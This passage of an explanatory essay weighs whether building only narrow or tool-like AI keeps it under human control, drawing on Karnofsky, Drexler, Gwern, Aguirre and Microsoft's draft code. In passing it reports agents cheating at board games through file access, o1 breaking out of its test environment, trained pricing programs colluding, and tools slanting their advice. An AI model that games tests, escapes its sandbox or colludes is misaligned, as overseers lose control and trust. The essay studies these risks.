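| Knowledge of many subjects | 63.1 | 54.7 |
| Average | 64.1 | 51.4 |

Zhao and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a smaller model that was still useful, but it is a failure for an operator who wants a model that can do only one thing.

Heavier pruning is possible for some tasks. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) started with GPT-OSS-20B, which is largely made up of blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. They removed the experts that did least during translation. Removing half the experts lowered translation quality only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. After they removed three-quarters and did some retraining, it was 0.902.

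Martin and colleagues tested only translation, so their results show how much a translation model can do without, but not how narrow the remaining model is. They suggest that the surviving experts also support following instructions and producing fluent text, which are useful for many other tasks. To show that a model is narrow, researchers would have to test whether the abilities they meant to remove are gone and whether a little retraining brings them back.

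### Restricting tools instead

An operator can also restrict a model's tools and permissions without changing what it knows. In the board-game test, Phan and colleagues removed several tools, but some agents still cheated in most games because they could use files and send requests. If an agent could only submit legal moves, it couldn't commit any of the acts that counted as cheating. It might still know how to write a program or contact another computer, but it couldn't do either.

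Pruning would prevent this cheating less reliably than restricting tools. Asking an engine for a move takes little skill, so a heavily pruned model might still manage it. Tool restrictions are also easier to check, because an operator can list an agent's tools but not everything a general model knows how to do.

Many jobs require tools that also make cheating possible. A programming agent has to change files, and one that fixes bugs may have good reason to read a project's history, which can contain the answer to a test. The operator can remove access to particular files but has to know beforehand which ones matter. CheatBench didn't repeat the board games with different sets of tools, so it doesn't show how much each permission contributes to cheating.

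Tool restrictions also don't prevent harmful text. The models that recommended robbery or electrocution did so just by answering questions, so the operator of an assistant that gives advice still has to worry about what the assistant learned in training.

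## Would building only specialised systems keep AI under human control?

An operator who takes tools away from a general model limits one system at a time. Several writers have proposed a broader policy of building powerful AI only in forms that are limited from the start. Their proposals differ in what they would limit, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

### Five proposals

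In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI. One reason Karnofsky gave in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, along with the likely consequences and other good options. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another.

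Karnofsky assumes that programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out. If so, they can leave out the second step even in an AI with general intelligence, so his tools needn't be narrow.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems would each do a bounded task, such as translation, and together eventually cover everything people want done. Developing new services would itself be a service, so progress wouldn't need a general agent that rewrites itself. His premise is that a collection of services isn't equivalent to one agent with one goal, even if every service is superhuman.

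In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants to stop developers from combining all three at or above the level of the best people, and have them build trustworthy tools instead. His proposals include caps on the computation used to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, even if they weren't careless, while developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. He leaves open building more independent systems later, once people know how to do it safely.

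Yampolskiy wants developers to build only narrow AI. His premise is that nobody can control a general superintelligence.

Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that the division would build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He expects such systems to be easier to align and contain. He was more definite in an article on interest.co.nz, writing that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence."

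These proposals would classify the same system differently. The plasma controller on TCV sends commands without anyone approving them, so it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but it is narrow enough for Yampolskiy's proposal. A general chatbot that only gives advice is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, but it isn't narrow.

### When people follow the advice

A tool that only displays its results can't lock the controls as the heater did, but it can still affect the world through the people who read its display. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the purpose of a route planner is for drivers to follow its directions. When enough of them do, traffic patterns change, and some roads can get worse for everyone.

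The advice also becomes harder to check as tasks become more complex. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute classed Karnofsky's tool as a "planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A driver can easily judge a route, but a plan for reorganising a hospital has thousands of consequences, and its summary can mention only a few. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that the summary may omit the drawback that matters most to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

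Drexler would address the risk of manipulation by choosing carefully what to reward. If a route planner is scored on how many drivers accept its routes, training will favour routes that look good. Making a slow route look attractive gains nothing if the score is instead based on how long each route would take to drive. He warns that competition may still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages". A company that earns money from every accepted suggestion has a reason to reward acceptance.

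*Tools want to become agents* raises the further difficulty that good advice from a tool may be to stop using it as a tool. If someone asks an AI tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself. The best plan for running a warehouse might therefore be to connect the AI to the warehouse's controls. This advice would involve no deception, and the owner could refuse it.

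### Systems that act are more useful

Gwern's main objection is that agents will outcompete tools. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

The pressure to remove the person who approves an AI's decisions grows as the AI improves. Suppose a program takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes five minutes to approve it. Removing the person saves about 8% of the total time. If a better program needs only three seconds, removing the person saves 99%.

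The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess engines. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but players later left most of the play to the engines. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning, because it can choose which data to collect. The cooling program BCOOLER illustrates this, because its networks had learned from past records alone to ignore the settings. But the engineers exposed the fault by testing changes themselves. This is close to Karnofsky's reply that a tool can explain what data it needs and leave people to decide whether to collect it.

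Gwern argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose not to act, so a good enough agent never does worse than a tool. This is true of the best performance an agent could reach, but it is little help to an operator choosing between an actual agent and an actual tool, because the agent may act when it shouldn't.

People can also keep some control without having to approve every decision first. Gwern cites Knight Capital as a firm whose business moves too fast for much human involvement, but an automatic check could have worked at that speed. Drexler adds that competition gives firms little reason to hand over strategic decisions. A firm that decides once a year whether to enter a new market gains almost nothing by deciding five minutes sooner.

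A stronger claim is that developers may be unable to keep their systems as tools even if they want to. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The agents that cheated at board games are further evidence that general models with access to files and other programs can do unexpected things. But the claim doesn't hold for every narrow system, since AlphaZero became superhuman without gaining any new kinds of action.

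### Many narrow services joined together

Suppose a shop uses four narrow programs, which forecast demand, order stock, set prices and write advertisements. A fifth program passes results between them and keeps whatever combination raises profit. The combined system might learn to order too little stock, advertise the shortage and raise the price. None of the four programs could do this alone, and the system could learn to do it even if no designer had thought of it.

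Drexler argues that a group of rational agents needn't maximise anything as a group, and that collusion between AI systems is "fragile and easily disrupted". Pricing simulations by Calvano and colleagues partly support him. Trained programs lost most of their extra profit when they met new rivals, but regained most of it with further training. Separate objectives therefore don't guarantee independent behaviour, especially if the same systems interact for a long time.

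Drexler himself lists emergent agent-like behaviour as a risk that needs more study. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

Joining services does have an advantage over building one large network, because the shop's owner can read what the programs send each other, block some of it, or replace one program without retraining the rest. The owner could also limit the fifth program to recommending combinations, which would make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

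Researchers have already connected narrow tools in this way. In *Nature* in 2025, Swanson and colleagues described a "Virtual Lab" in which a team of general language models designed antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19. With high-level guidance from a human researcher, the language models planned how to use specialised programs that could only propose, predict or score proteins. The combined system was not narrow, even though it relied on these narrow programs.

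### Do general models overtake specialised ones?

A policy of building only narrow systems gives up less if those systems are the best at their tasks. In mathematics, narrow systems soon lost their lead. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but a year later general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of six. The general models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so expert mathematicians had to check them. But general models can also write proofs in Lean, a formal language that software can check, so operators don't need a narrow prover to have proofs checked automatically.

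In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network, trained on past weather, alongside its physics-based model. Protein design also relies heavily on neural networks, trained on protein sequences and structures. In both fields, the specialised systems learn from large collections of measurements, which differ greatly from the text that language models mainly train on.

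That advantage may not keep these fields using narrow systems. Developers can add such measurements to a general model's training, or let the general model run the specialised program, as the Virtual Lab did. Drexler accepts that broad knowledge can improve a narrow service such as translation, but argues that a system can know a great deal and still have a bounded task. That argument is harder to rely on for general models, given the evidence on cheating and fine-tuning in the previous section.

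### What Microsoft did next

Suleyman's own examples were less specialised than his description suggests. His main one was MAI-DxO, which diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors reached about 20% at best. MAI-DxO coordinates general language models, and it achieved its best result with OpenAI's o3. Another was an AI companion that would help people learn, act and be productive, which covers more than one domain.

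In 2026 the company moved further towards general models. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes MAI-Base-2, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained on a vast range of text, images and other data. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) interviewed Ali Farhadi, who leads the Superintelligence team, about building the company's own leading models and tuning them for particular industries. This tuning comes after general training and doesn't remove what the model has already learned. The website that carries Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also offers separate models for transcription, images and speech, so the company hasn't abandoned specialised systems.

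Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, relies on rules of behaviour. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the code would require Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that models must also stay within the bounds their operators set, and that any AI systems they delegate work to must obey limits at least as strict. Microsoft plans to use the final version to guide its models from 2027. If the company enforces these rules only through training, they will be no more binding than the plasma controller's learned limits.

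MAI-Base-2 also shows a difficulty with Aguirre's caps on computation. 凤凰网 reports that Suleyman told employees it outperformed the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training computation. A cap that would have stopped the OpenAI model could therefore have allowed a better one. Computation is easier to measure than generality or autonomy, but regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as training methods improve.

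### Obedient and still dangerous

These proposals mainly address whether people can control an AI. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company showed why control isn't enough. Their molecule-design program rewarded predicted medical usefulness and penalised predicted toxicity. As an experiment, they changed the objective to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, though the researchers made none of them.

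The program did exactly what its operators asked, and they could have stopped it at any time. The danger in this case came from the researchers' ability to easily redirect the program to a new goal, which is one of the five abilities that make up controllability.

A narrow design program doesn't understand what its user intends, so it can't refuse a harmful request, whereas a general model sometimes can. Microsoft's draft code forbids its models to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and operators can't override that. Protecting the public may therefore require a system that is less obedient to its operator.

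Biological design tools need safeguards other than specialisation. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, which makes the model less useful for designing such viruses. But they released the model openly, so someone with the right data and skills could try to train it on the omitted viruses.

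As another safeguard, companies that make DNA to order compare requests with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software often missed them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they don't know how many would have been harmful. Their results suggest that screening can be improved, but it protects people only if DNA suppliers use it.

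Some people who favour tools recognise this problem. Drexler warns that AI services could empower "bad actors". Aguirre argues that society can govern the risks of tools much as it governs those of other powerful technologies. Whether society can do so depends more on laboratories, suppliers and governments than on how narrow the tools are.

### Control through institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly but gradually. New methods have to become products, and organisations then have to adopt them and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, during which more and more human work will consist of controlling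 AI.

On this view, the choice between narrow and general systems matters less than how people use them. An organisation can audit a system, monitor it, restrict its permissions and add automatic cut-outs. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the information to tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and banks have to provide much of the protection. DNA screening is another safeguard that works outside the model.

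The flash crash and the cooling trials support part of this argument, because the exchange's automatic pause and the engineers' corrections both worked from outside the programs. But institutions can provide control only if they take precautions, and Knight Capital, an established firm in a regulated market, had neglected simple ones.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander replied that adoption can be much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because workers start using AI without waiting for their employers. AI developers can also use their own systems for research immediately. If so, institutions may not have decades to adapt.

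Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as the median outcome, not a certainty. They favour resilience, by which they mean a society able to withstand and recover from failures whatever their cause. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Aguirre thinks waiting is more dangerous, because he expects general AI to exceed human abilities within years and doubts that anyone could then regain control.

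### Facts and acceptable costs

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how much performance a system loses when a person has to approve its actions, how often connected services behave in ways none of them would alone, and how quickly organisations adopt AI. They can also test whether a narrow medical system is as accurate as a general one.

But suppose the narrow system diagnoses 85% of difficult cases correctly and the general one 90%. Choosing the narrow system would mean 50 more wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 difficult cases. Someone who thinks the general system carries a small risk of a very large disaster might accept those extra errors, while a patient with a rare disease might not. They could disagree about which system to build even if they accepted all the same measurements.

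*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft says it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Gwern doubts that such restraint can last when competitors offer something better.

Suleyman acknowledges a collective action problem, in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. A company might willingly give up some performance if its rivals did the same, but not if it would lose customers to them. Aguirre's caps and liability rules would change that choice by applying the restrictions to everyone. People who would rather take the risk would also have to give up performance.
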